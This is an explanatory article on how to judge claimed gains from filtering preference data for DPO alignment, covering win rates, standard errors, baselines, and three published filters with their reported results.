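# Testing whether filtering preference data improves aligned language models: baselines, sample sizes, repeated runs and datasets

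## Preference data, filters and what a claimed gain means

Preference alignment is a late stage of language model training. The model can already write fluent text and follow simple instructions, and its developers now want it to give answers that people prefer. To train it, they use comparisons in which a person, or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt and its two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, form a preference pair. Public datasets hold tens of thousands of these pairs.

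Some of those pairs are mislabeled, and in others the two responses are about equally good. Researchers may therefore apply a filter, a rule that scores preference pairs and keeps only some of them for training. The share it keeps is the keep rate. Many papers report that a model trained on the filtered pairs outperforms one trained on all the pairs, sometimes at a keep rate of 10%. Whether to believe such a report depends on what the researchers compared and how much the result would have changed if they had repeated the whole comparison.

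### One pair, and how a model learns from it

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints several preference pairs from Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small public dataset. One pair is clearly labelled correctly. Its prompt asks for the sum of 62944725 and 438869736559012, with "equations/math only, no commentary". The chosen response is the bare equation with the correct total, 438869799503737. The rejected response opens with commentary, miscopies both numbers and gives about a tenth of the right answer. In another pair, the prompt asks the model to punctuate a headline about a ferry trip. The rejected response is the punctuated headline. The chosen response adds a long travelogue that the prompt didn't request, and Gao and colleagues count this pair among the likely labelling errors.

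Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from two copies of the same model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training adjusts the other so as to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,c(y_w) - c(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad c(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

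Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (w for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen copy. The change $c(y)$ is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference; 0.1 and 0.01 are common values. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

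Each training step raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair has more influence when the model's current ordering of the two responses disagrees with the label. This weighting is sensible if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, it gives extra influence to a pair that should have none. This is one reason to expect that removing a few bad pairs might help.

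### External and implicit margins

Many filters score a pair by a margin, a number for how clearly the chosen response beats the rejected one. In the earlier addition pair, a reward model, a separate network that gives a response a single quality score, might give the chosen response 2.1 and the rejected one 0.6 (these numbers are invented). The external margin is the difference, 1.5.

The implicit margin needs no reward model. It comes from how DPO changed a model's probabilities for the two responses, which researchers record as logarithms because the probability of any long text is tiny:

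| Response | Log-probability before DPO | Log-probability after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42.0 | −40.5 | +1.5 |
| Rejected | −55.0 | −57.0 | −2.0 |

The implicit margin is 1.5 − (−2.0) = 3.5. Rafailov and colleagues multiply this by $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes 0.35. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) omits $\beta$. This doesn't change the ranking of the pairs, but a fixed cut-off would have to be rescaled. The DPO loss for this pair is $-\log \sigma(0.35) \approx 0.53$. Before training it was 0.69, because the two copies of the model were identical and the margin was zero.

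Both margins depend on the models used to compute them. Deng and colleagues compute the external margin with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the implicit margin, they train a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 randomly drawn pairs and compare it with the same model before that training. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, they find that the two margins correlate only weakly, and some pairs with a large positive implicit margin have a strongly negative external one. So two filters meant to keep the clear pairs may keep quite different ones.

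### From a dataset to a win rate

In a typical experiment, Deng and colleagues filter UltraFeedback down to 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the dataset, and run DPO on those pairs for two passes. The trained model then answers test prompts that were not used in training. It chooses each word partly at random, at a "temperature" of 0.7 (higher values mean more randomness), so a second attempt would produce different answers. A judge, here a version of GPT-4, compares each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the judge picks the trained model's answer.

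A gain is the filtered model's win rate minus that of a baseline model, which researchers get by repeating the same steps with a baseline in place of the filter. A claimed gain is meaningful only with a named baseline, because its size and sign depend on which one is used. Suppose the filtered model scores 22%, a model trained on 6,000 randomly drawn pairs scores 20%, and a model trained on all 61,000 pairs scores 23%. The gain is then 2 percentage points over the random subset and −1 point over the full dataset.

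Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give theoretical reasons to evaluate a model by generating and judging answers rather than by its DPO loss. They require an evaluation to score a preferred response higher and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both requirements. They also show that a lower DPO loss need not bring a higher win rate. The loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, and a model can learn to rank those correctly while shifting probability towards bad responses outside it. However, a win rate always depends on the prompts, reference answers and judge, and their proof leaves those choices to the experimenter.

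For chat models the usual choice is AlpacaEval 2, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe in detail. It has 805 fixed prompts, most of them short: EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, lists a mean length of 165 characters. The reference answers are fixed too. They come from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, and a GPT-4 Turbo model is also the default judge. For each prompt $i$ the judge sees both answers in random order and returns a probability $p_i$ that the evaluated model's answer is better. The score is the average,

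$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} p_i ,$$

so GPT-4 Turbo scores exactly 50% against itself. The original AlpacaEval has the same 805 prompts but takes its reference answers from a much weaker model, text-davinci-003, and the two scales are not interchangeable. With the whole of UltraFeedback as training data, Deng and colleagues report 81% for a 3-billion-parameter model on the original and 15% for an 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2.

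### Four statistical terms

An average over 805 prompts is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of prompts that would have served equally well. The score on the whole population is the quantity of interest, and the standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and that value. For a win rate $p$ (as a fraction) from $n$ yes-or-no verdicts it is

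$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

With $p = 0.20$ and $n = 805$ this comes to 1.4 percentage points. AlpacaEval 2's verdicts are probabilities, which vary less than yes-or-no answers, so the formula gives too large a value for them.

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 17.2% to 22.8%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

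A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. If the earlier scores of 22% and 20% come from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{1.46^2 + 1.41^2} \approx 2.0$ points. The observed gain is about one standard error, and the p-value is about 0.32. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that the filter does nothing, 0.32 is not the probability that the filter does nothing.

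Statistical power is the probability that a test will reach significance when the true gain has a given size. If the true gain here were 2 points, this comparison would detect it about one time in six, so a null result would be weak evidence that the filter is useless. Miller shows that testing both models on the same prompts and analysing the difference in score on each prompt usually increases power, because models tend to do badly on the same prompts.

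### What could have come out differently

All the calculations so far concern variation from the choice of test prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of one model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because the standard deviation of each count is 5.

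Sampling also adds variation, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a Python library for such analyses, two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. The judge's verdicts vary too. In AlpacaEval's tests of its original GPT-4 judge, which collected four verdicts per pair of answers, a single verdict differed from the majority of the other three about 15% of the time. AlpacaEval stores and reuses each verdict, so scoring the same answers again returns the same number and can make the judge look more consistent than it is. Adding prompts does not average out a judge's constant biases, such as a bias toward long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate.

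The trained model also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. A new seed gives a somewhat different model from the same pairs. A random-subset baseline depends on which pairs were drawn. The filter may have a random part too. For example, the implicit margins of Deng and colleagues depend on which 2,000 pairs their small model trained on. Researchers also choose a preference dataset and a base model, the model that DPO starts from. Datasets differ in where the prompts came from, which models wrote the responses and who labelled them.

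### Three claims of growing breadth

A paper that reports a gain of 5 points may be making any of three claims. The narrowest is that this trained model beats that one. A broader claim is that the filter beats the baseline on this dataset, meaning that someone who repeated the training would usually see a gain. The broadest is that the filter helps on preference datasets generally, and this is the one that matters to a developer with new data. A simple model shows how they differ. Write the observed gain as

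$$\hat{g} = \mu + d + r + e .$$

Here $\mu$ is the filter's average true gain over all the datasets and base models of interest, and $d$ is how far the true gain on this dataset, with this base model, differs from that average. Chance variation in the training runs is $r$, and chance variation in the evaluation is $e$. The claim about two trained models concerns $\mu + d + r$, so only $e$ is noise. The claim about this dataset concerns $\mu + d$, so $r$ and $e$ are both noise. The general claim concerns only $\mu$, so $d$, $r$ and $e$ are all noise.

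As an invented example, suppose that $e$, $r$ and $d$ are independent and have typical sizes of 2, 1.5 and 3 points. The standard error is then 2.0 points for the claim about two models, $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$ for the claim about this dataset, and $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.9$ for the general claim. The same 5-point gain is 2.5, 2.0 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so it is significant for the two narrower claims but not for the general one. Ten times as many test prompts and judged answers would cut $e$ to about 0.6 points but reduce the standard error for the general claim only from 3.9 to 3.4.

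| Source of variation | This model beats that one | The filter beats the baseline on this dataset | The filter helps generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | must cover | must cover | must cover |
| Sampled answers | must cover | must cover | must cover |
| Judge | must cover | must cover | must cover |
| Seed | – | must cover | must cover |
| Random draw of a subset | – | must cover | must cover |
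| Base model | – | must cover, or name the one used | must cover |
| Dataset | – | – | must cover |

An experiment covers a source of variation by varying it and including the resulting spread in the standard error. The alternative is to hold the source fixed and say so in the claim. For example, "better according to GPT-4 Turbo" is a valid claim, but narrower than "better".

The dataset row matters because a filter can help on some datasets and hurt on others. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 pairs with the largest implicit margins, after discarding extreme values, and compared it with the same model trained on 2,000 random pairs. The model trained on filtered pairs scored 8 points higher on HH, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 7 points higher on UltraFeedback. On TL;DR, which consists of summaries of Reddit posts, it scored almost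 16 points lower, at 30.75% compared with 46.5%. With 400 test prompts, the standard error of that last difference is about 3.4 points even without pairing, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the loss. They report only one score for each filter and dataset, so some of the difference could still be due to luck in training. Still, tests on HH and UltraFeedback alone would have given no warning of the loss on TL;DR.

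## Three published filters and the gains reported for them

Three filters published in 2025 rank preference pairs at least partly by implicit margin, but they keep different pairs. All three papers report gains over training on the full dataset. Selective DPO, from Gao and colleagues, keeps the half of a dataset with the largest implicit margins. BeeS, from Deng and colleagues, keeps the tenth that scores highest on a combination of implicit and external margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the tenth with the smallest implicit margins.

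### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model even when the label is right, and that training on them harms the model. To measure difficulty, they recorded when the model learned each of 300 held-out pairs in 40 training runs, ten for each of four models. They counted a pair as learned at the step after which the implicit margin, multiplied by $\beta$, stayed above 0.4. The order was much the same from run to run. Tracking every pair after every step would take too much computation for a whole dataset, so the filter instead scores each pair by its DPO loss under a model that did not see the pair in training. The two measures rank pairs almost identically, with correlations above 0.92 for all four models.

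The filter has five steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves. Run DPO on each half separately, starting both times from the model to be aligned.
2. With each of the two trained models, compute the DPO loss on every pair in the half that it did not see.
3. Repeat with two new random splits. This gives six trained models and three losses for every pair.
4. Average the three losses and keep the half of the dataset with the lowest averages.
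5. Run DPO on the kept pairs, in order from lowest to highest loss.

A pair's DPO loss always falls as its implicit margin grows. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value used here, margins of 3.5, 0 and −3.5 give losses of 0.676, 0.693 and 0.711. Keeping the pairs with the lowest loss therefore keeps those with the largest implicit margins, though averaging three losses for each pair can change the order slightly.

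A simpler explanation would be that the difficult pairs are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues tested this on one model and one dataset by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the most difficult 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, and they conclude that label errors are not the main cause. But if a third of those pairs were mislabeled, swapping all of them would leave two thirds with wrong labels, so the result rules out only that most of them were mislabeled. Better evidence for their own explanation comes from three sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model. The best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter version to 81% for the 14-billion one, which is the expected pattern if larger models can handle more difficult pairs.

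The main results come from filtering UltraFeedback and keeping 50% of the data. Arena-Hard is another chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with exact answers.

| Score (%) | Mistral-7B, full dataset | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, full dataset | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
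| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The length-controlled gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points. The raw gains are larger, at 16.4 and 9.8 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. The filter also discards difficult pairs, many of which involve calculation, and Mistral's score on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark halves. Part of that drop is due to formatting, because the model often gives a correct answer in a conversational style that the scoring script rejects. When the filter keeps 60% of the pairs, the score recovers to 28.6.

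Gao and colleagues took the full-dataset DPO scores from an earlier paper on a different training method, SimPO, but tuned the learning rate of their own runs over five values. A 12-point gain over full-dataset DPO therefore includes the effect of any differences between the two groups' code and settings. Such effects can be large. When Gao and colleagues repeated Selective DPO with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the length-controlled win rate for Llama-3-8B was 21.1% instead of 24.9%. That would reduce the gain from 6.7 points to 2.9.

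In a better-controlled exploratory experiment in the same paper, Gao and colleagues ran full-dataset DPO themselves, on four models and two datasets, with three seeds. They tuned the learning rate for the full dataset and reused it for the filtered data, which should if anything have helped the baseline. The filtered runs still did better for every model on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from removing pairs, not from their order. The judge was a reward model rather than GPT-4 Turbo, so this experiment supports the direction of the gains in the table but provides little evidence of their size.

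### BeeS

Deng and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model of reward, random label errors pull the learned weights towards zero. If the labels were pure noise, the best-fitting weights would be exactly zero. Pairs with a large margin are less likely to be mislabelled, and selecting them moves the weights back away from zero. Any single margin may itself be wrong, so BeeS combines two.

It converts each margin $m_i$ into a number between 0 and 1,

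$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L},$$

where clip replaces values below $L$ with $L$ and values above $U$ with $U$. The lower limit $L$ is −2. The upper limit $U$ lies near the top of the observed margins, so that a few extreme values do not stretch the scale. The combined score is

$$P = \frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_1\,p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)},$$

which is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence with even odds at the start. BeeS then keeps the pairs with the highest $P$.

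The pair from the previous section has an external margin of 1.5 and an implicit margin of 3.5. If $U = 8$ for both, then $p_1 = 0.35$, $p_2 = 0.55$ and $P \approx 0.40$. A pair with an external margin of 6 and an implicit margin of −2.5 would have $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0$, so $P = 0$. A strongly negative margin from either source is therefore enough to exclude a pair, even when the other margin is high. $P$ works as a ranking score but is not a calibrated probability, because a margin of zero, which favours neither response, becomes 0.2 here instead of 0.5.

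In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues keep 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the dataset, and compare the results with their own runs on the full dataset. Llama-UltraFeedback combines UltraFeedback's prompts with responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Model and training data | Length-controlled: full → BeeS | Raw: full → BeeS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base, UltraFeedback | 17.3 → 19.5 | 15.3 → 19.1 |
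| Llama-3-8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 28.6 → 30.0 | 26.5 → 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 19.9 → 21.7 | 16.5 → 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 32.3 → 36.4 | 32.4 → 36.5 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 18.0 → 26.0 | 18.8 → 20.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct | 39.7 → 46.2 | 38.2 → 43.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B Instruct | 50.0 → 50.2 | 46.8 → 49.7 |

The abstract summarises these results as improvements of 3 to 8 points, but length-controlled gains range from 0.2 to 8.0 points and raw gains from 1.8 to 5.5. All fourteen differences are positive, which is more persuasive than any one of them. However, they are not independent, because every model answers the same 805 prompts. Both Llama models were also trained on the same UltraFeedback subset, since BeeS chooses pairs without using the model to be aligned.

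Deng and colleagues also filtered data that the model generates during training, keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs in each of three rounds. Compared with training without the filter, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B Base was 1.3 points lower after one round and 3.3 points higher after three.

The gains depend on other training choices too. The BeeS experiments mostly use $\beta = 0.1$. When Deng and colleagues instead trained two models on 6,000 high-margin pairs with $\beta = 0.01$, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. A smaller learning rate, or stopping after one pass over the data, prevented this. That may be why Selective DPO, which makes only one pass, can use $\beta = 0.01$.

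### Keeping the smallest margins

Qi and colleagues, by contrast, treat difficult pairs as the most useful for training. Their filter needs no training of its own because it computes implicit margins from two public versions of a Llama-3 model, one from before preference training and one from after. It then keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

Their argument is based on how DPO weights pairs. The gradient of the loss, which determines how far a pair moves the model's parameters, contains the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin. The factor equals one half when $m$ is zero and shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows.

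The argument has gaps when the margin is negative. The factor keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls below zero, so mislabeled pairs may receive the most weight. Qi and colleagues assume that well-labelled data has no negative margins, but they state in a footnote that they rank by the signed value, so any pairs with negative margins come first.

The other gap is that $m$ is the margin of the model being trained. At the first training step every margin is zero, so the factor is one half for every pair. Margins from a different model can predict later gradients only if the same pairs are difficult for both models. Gao and colleagues observed a consistent learning order, which gives some support to that assumption.

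Qi and colleagues tested the filter on four datasets, running DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3. The judge was GPT-4o. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

| Dataset | Pairs before filtering | Length-controlled: full → filtered | Raw: full → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.8 → 17.9 | 16.5 → 16.7 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.1 → 20.6 | 17.5 → 19.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 → 18.4 | 16.8 → 19.5 |
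| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.7 → 19.9 | 17.9 → 19.4 |

The filtered model is ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 2.7 points, and on SHP the two models are nearly tied. The standard error for one win rate of this size is about 1.4 points, so most of these differences are too small to interpret alone. The evidence that filtering saves computation is stronger. On Skywork, scoring the pairs and training on the selected tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for the full dataset.

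Qi and colleagues also train reward models with 2 billion parameters on the filtered data and test them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. They write that the filtered data beats the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but their table shows this in 11 of 20 comparisons, or 55%. The models trained on filtered data score higher overall only for SHP. They score lower in the reasoning category on all four datasets, by 22 points on Skywork (61.4% against 83.5%).

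### Do the filters contradict each other?

Suppose ten pairs have implicit margins of −4, −2, −1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Selective DPO would keep the five pairs with margins of 2 or more. The filter of Qi and colleagues would keep only the pair at −4. BeeS would probably keep the pair at 9, if its external margin were also high. None of the filters would keep the pair at 0.2, which is the most ambiguous. Given the same margins, Selective DPO and the filter of Qi and colleagues could never keep the same pair.

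Deng and colleagues tested both ends of the ranking. After removing extreme values, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative implicit margins. Its win rate on UltraFeedback was 37%, compared with 90% for the 2,000 pairs with the largest margins and 83% for random pairs. The most negative margins also did far worse than random pairs on HH and TL;DR. Pairs with margins near zero did slightly worse than random pairs on all three datasets. Small margins therefore did worse than random selection whether "small" means most negative or closest to zero.

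But the margins in the three papers do not come from comparable models:

| | Selective DPO | BeeS | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of implicit margins | six copies of the model to be aligned, each trained on half the dataset | a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset | a public 8-billion-parameter model that had completed preference training |
| Pairs kept | largest margins, 50% | highest combined score, about 10% | smallest margins, 10% |
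| Margins divided by response length | no | no | no |

For Selective DPO and BeeS, a negative margin means that the label conflicts with what a model learned from other pairs in the same dataset. For Qi and colleagues, it means that the label conflicts with what a finished model learned elsewhere. Such a pair might be an error, or it might contain something the finished model lacks. When Qi and colleagues replaced their selector with two other pairs of public models, the RewardBench score on Skywork changed by only about one point. All of those selectors were finished models, so the test does not cover the lightly trained kind that BeeS uses.

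The cut-offs also differ. The 2,000 most negative pairs of Deng and colleagues are the bottom 2% or 3% of each dataset, while a keep rate of 10% also includes pairs ranked higher. How many of those pairs have negative margins depends on the selector, and Qi and colleagues do not report the number. The very lowest pairs may be harmful. In one of Qi and colleagues' results, reward models trained on the lowest 5% of SHP scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 70.1% for the full dataset. Lack of data is unlikely to explain the lower score, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs. The filter kept a third as many from UltraFeedback, and the score there was 73.3%. Adding the next 5% of SHP may dilute the harm from the most negative pairs.

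Length normalisation cannot explain why the three main methods disagree, because none of them divides margins by response length. An implicit margin adds up contributions from every token (a word or part of a word), so long responses tend to have large margins, whether positive or negative. When Qi and colleagues divided each response's contribution by its length, the RewardBench score on Skywork fell from 75.9% to 74.2%.

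Qi and colleagues include Selective DPO as a baseline, under the name SDPO, and report that their own filter beats it on every dataset in the DPO experiments. This does not settle which filter is better, because their baseline differs from the published Selective DPO. They kept 10% of the pairs rather than 50%, and they describe SDPO as choosing pairs with a large margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas the published method has no uncertainty term.

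Other studies also disagree about which preference gaps help. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, cite two studies in which larger gaps help DPO and two in which moderate gaps do. Their own experiments suggest that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the rejected response matters little. The gap measures only the difference between the two, so it can miss how good the chosen response is. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) splits UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the difference in their ratings and trains on 5,000 pairs from each. The group with the smallest differences gave the worst results under standard DPO. The paper links such pairs to a known failure in which training makes the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one.

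Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, recommend keeping pairs with mid-range scores. They measured how closely the gradient from each training pair matched the average gradient on a separate validation set, then continued training on the lowest, middle or highest third. The lowest third worsened performance on held-out pairs, the highest third led to overfitting, and only the middle third gave steady improvement. Because this measure takes a lot of computation, their filter instead keeps pairs in the middle range of both the implicit margin and a second score based on DPO loss. They report an average gain of 13.6 points over training on the full dataset when the filter kept 50% to 64% of the pairs. They also find that a pair can help one model and harm another, which would limit any general rule about large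 or small margins.

So the filters apply opposite rules, but their published gains could all be real, because they come from different selectors, cut-offs and models. On strongly negative margins, the evidence favours Deng and colleagues, who varied only which end of the ranking they kept and found very large differences. The same comparison is still missing for the selector of Qi and colleagues at a keep rate of 10%.

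### What the papers report about repeated runs

None of the three papers gives a standard error or a spread across seeds for its main AlpacaEval 2 results. Gao and colleagues come closest. They used three seeds in their exploratory experiment and ten runs per model size in their experiment on the best keep rate, and both experiments used a reward model as judge. Qi and colleagues mention neither seeds nor error bars.

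In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, Deng and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. They say such experiments are "typically costly and relatively robust". Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the full dataset does take substantial compute, about nine hours on four A100 graphics processors. But training on a tenth of the pairs should take about an hour, so repeating the filtered runs would have required fairly little compute. They don't report any measurement of robustness, which would require repeated runs.

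Three papers are too few to show how common this is, but surveys of neighbouring fields have found similar habits. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a systematic review of machine learning papers, found that 32% gave confidence intervals for their performance figures and only 3% formally tested a new algorithm against a suitable baseline. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined 221 papers from one 2023 conference on outlining structures in medical images. More than half reported no measure of variability and just one gave confidence intervals, although 83% claimed to outperform the state of the art. Neither survey covers preference training, so neither gives a rate for papers on preference filters.

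## Which baseline filters a new filter has to beat

A model trained on filtered pairs can beat one trained on the full dataset for reasons that have little to do with the new filter. For example, its training run may have been shorter, or a much simpler rule might have found pairs that work just as well. Each baseline tests one such explanation by keeping the suspected cause, such as a shorter run, and leaving out the new filter.

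| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Full dataset, same number of passes | Filtering brings no practical benefit |
| Full dataset, same number of training steps | The full run trained for too long |
| Several random subsets of the same size | Any subset of this size would have done as well |
| The pairs with the longest responses | The filter works only by favouring long responses |
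| A single external or implicit margin | A simple score accounts for the gain, and the rest of the method adds nothing |
| The new filter reversed | The direction of the ranking makes no difference |

The full dataset is the most practical of these baselines, since a developer who already has the labelled pairs can train on all of them and skip the filter. It is also the least useful for explaining a filter's effect, because the filtered and full runs differ in the number of pairs, the number of training steps and which pairs they use.

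### Why "10% of the data beats all of it" is ambiguous

Deng and colleagues trained every model for two passes over its data, so their full UltraFeedback run processed about 122,000 pairs, counting repeats, and their filtered run processed 12,000. Each training step updates the model's weights once, using a small batch of pairs. With an assumed batch size of 128, the full run took 955 steps and the filtered run took 94. If the filtered run scores higher after the same number of passes, the chosen pairs may be better than the others, or 955 steps may be too many and almost any run of 94 steps would have scored higher.

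Overlong training is a realistic worry. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues with a 3-billion-parameter model, training on 2,000 random pairs from TL;DR gave a win rate of 46.5%, while training on the full dataset of about 93,000 pairs gave 36.75%. A paper could have truthfully reported that 2% of the data beat the full dataset by almost 10 points, even though no filter was used. On UltraFeedback the random pairs were 2 points ahead of the full dataset, and on HH they were 8 points behind. The full dataset can therefore be an easy or a hard baseline, and researchers need to test a random subset to find out which.

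The direct test is to train on the full dataset for as many steps as the filtered run takes. For the UltraFeedback run of Deng and colleagues, that would mean training once on 12,000 different pairs, about a fifth of the dataset. The random-subset baseline uses the same number of steps but trains twice on 6,000 pairs. If the filtered run makes only one pass, the two baselines are the same, because a full-dataset run that stops after 6,000 pairs has trained on a random 6,000. The shorter full-dataset run needs its own learning-rate schedule. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a finished short run.

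Another option is to give every run the same number of pairs from the start. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, ran DPO for one pass on 30,000 pairs in every comparison. One experiment grouped prompts by how much the quality scores of five different models' responses varied. Training on low-variance prompts scored 3.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than training on higher-variance prompts. Neither the amount of data nor the length of training can explain those differences. This design cannot show whether training on the chosen 30,000 pairs is better than training on all the available pairs.

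### How much BeeS adds to a simpler filter

BeeS combines an external and an implicit margin, so the obvious simpler rivals are the two margins on their own. Deng and colleagues report both, along with a random subset and a filter called Low-Gap. Low-Gap uses a score for how much the prompt helps a model to predict a response, and keeps pairs whose two responses have almost the same score. Each subset has 6,000 pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B:

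| Training data | Base, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 9.61 | 22.92 | 9.61 | 22.92 |
| Random subset | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
| Low-Gap | 13.93 | 28.19 | 11.12 | 34.95 |
| External margin only | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Implicit margin only | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
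| BeeS | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |
| Full dataset | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |

On UltraFeedback, BeeS beats the random subset by 7.2 points for the base model and 7.3 for the instruct model, but it beats the implicit margin alone by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. These smaller gaps are far below the standard error of a single win rate, which is about 1.4 points or more here. On this dataset, the implicit margin therefore gives nearly all of the gain over random selection without the external reward model or the formula that combines the two.

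In the Llama-UltraFeedback columns, by contrast, the external margin is the better of the two simple filters, and BeeS beats it by 0.6 and 1.3 points. The implicit margin, which was almost as good as BeeS on UltraFeedback, trails BeeS by about 2.7 points in both columns. On raw win rate, BeeS beats the better single margin by 1.0 to 1.7 points in all four settings.

Comparing BeeS with the better margin in each column is slightly unfair to BeeS, because a developer has to pick a margin before seeing the test scores. Averaged over the four columns, BeeS scores 26.9%, the implicit margin 25.4% and the external margin 24.8%. So the best argument for combining the margins is that it protects against picking the wrong one, and on this benchmark that protection adds about 1.5 to 2 points on average.

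The earlier experiment with 2,000 pairs gives stronger support for BeeS. On TL;DR, BeeS reached 83.25%, compared with 66.25% for the external margin and 30.75% for the implicit one. With 400 test prompts, a 17-point lead is much too large to be explained by chance in which prompts were chosen. But BeeS was only half a point ahead of the external margin on UltraFeedback, and 2 points behind the implicit margin on HH.

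The random-subset run in the same table took as many steps as BeeS but scored 0.8 to 8.3 points below the full-dataset run in all four columns, so shorter training alone does not produce the BeeS gains here. The table doesn't show whether a full-dataset run of intermediate length, such as one pass, would have caught up with BeeS.

The gains of 5 to 10 points over random selection may also partly reflect too little training on the random subset. On UltraFeedback, the instruct model's length-controlled score was 22.92% before training and 22.74% after training on the random subset, which suggests that 6,000 random pairs hardly changed the model at this learning rate. Deng and colleagues observed that the DPO loss fell fastest on the pairs BeeS chose, so the same number of steps probably changed the model more. Training on a random subset with a higher learning rate or more passes might close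 part of the gap.

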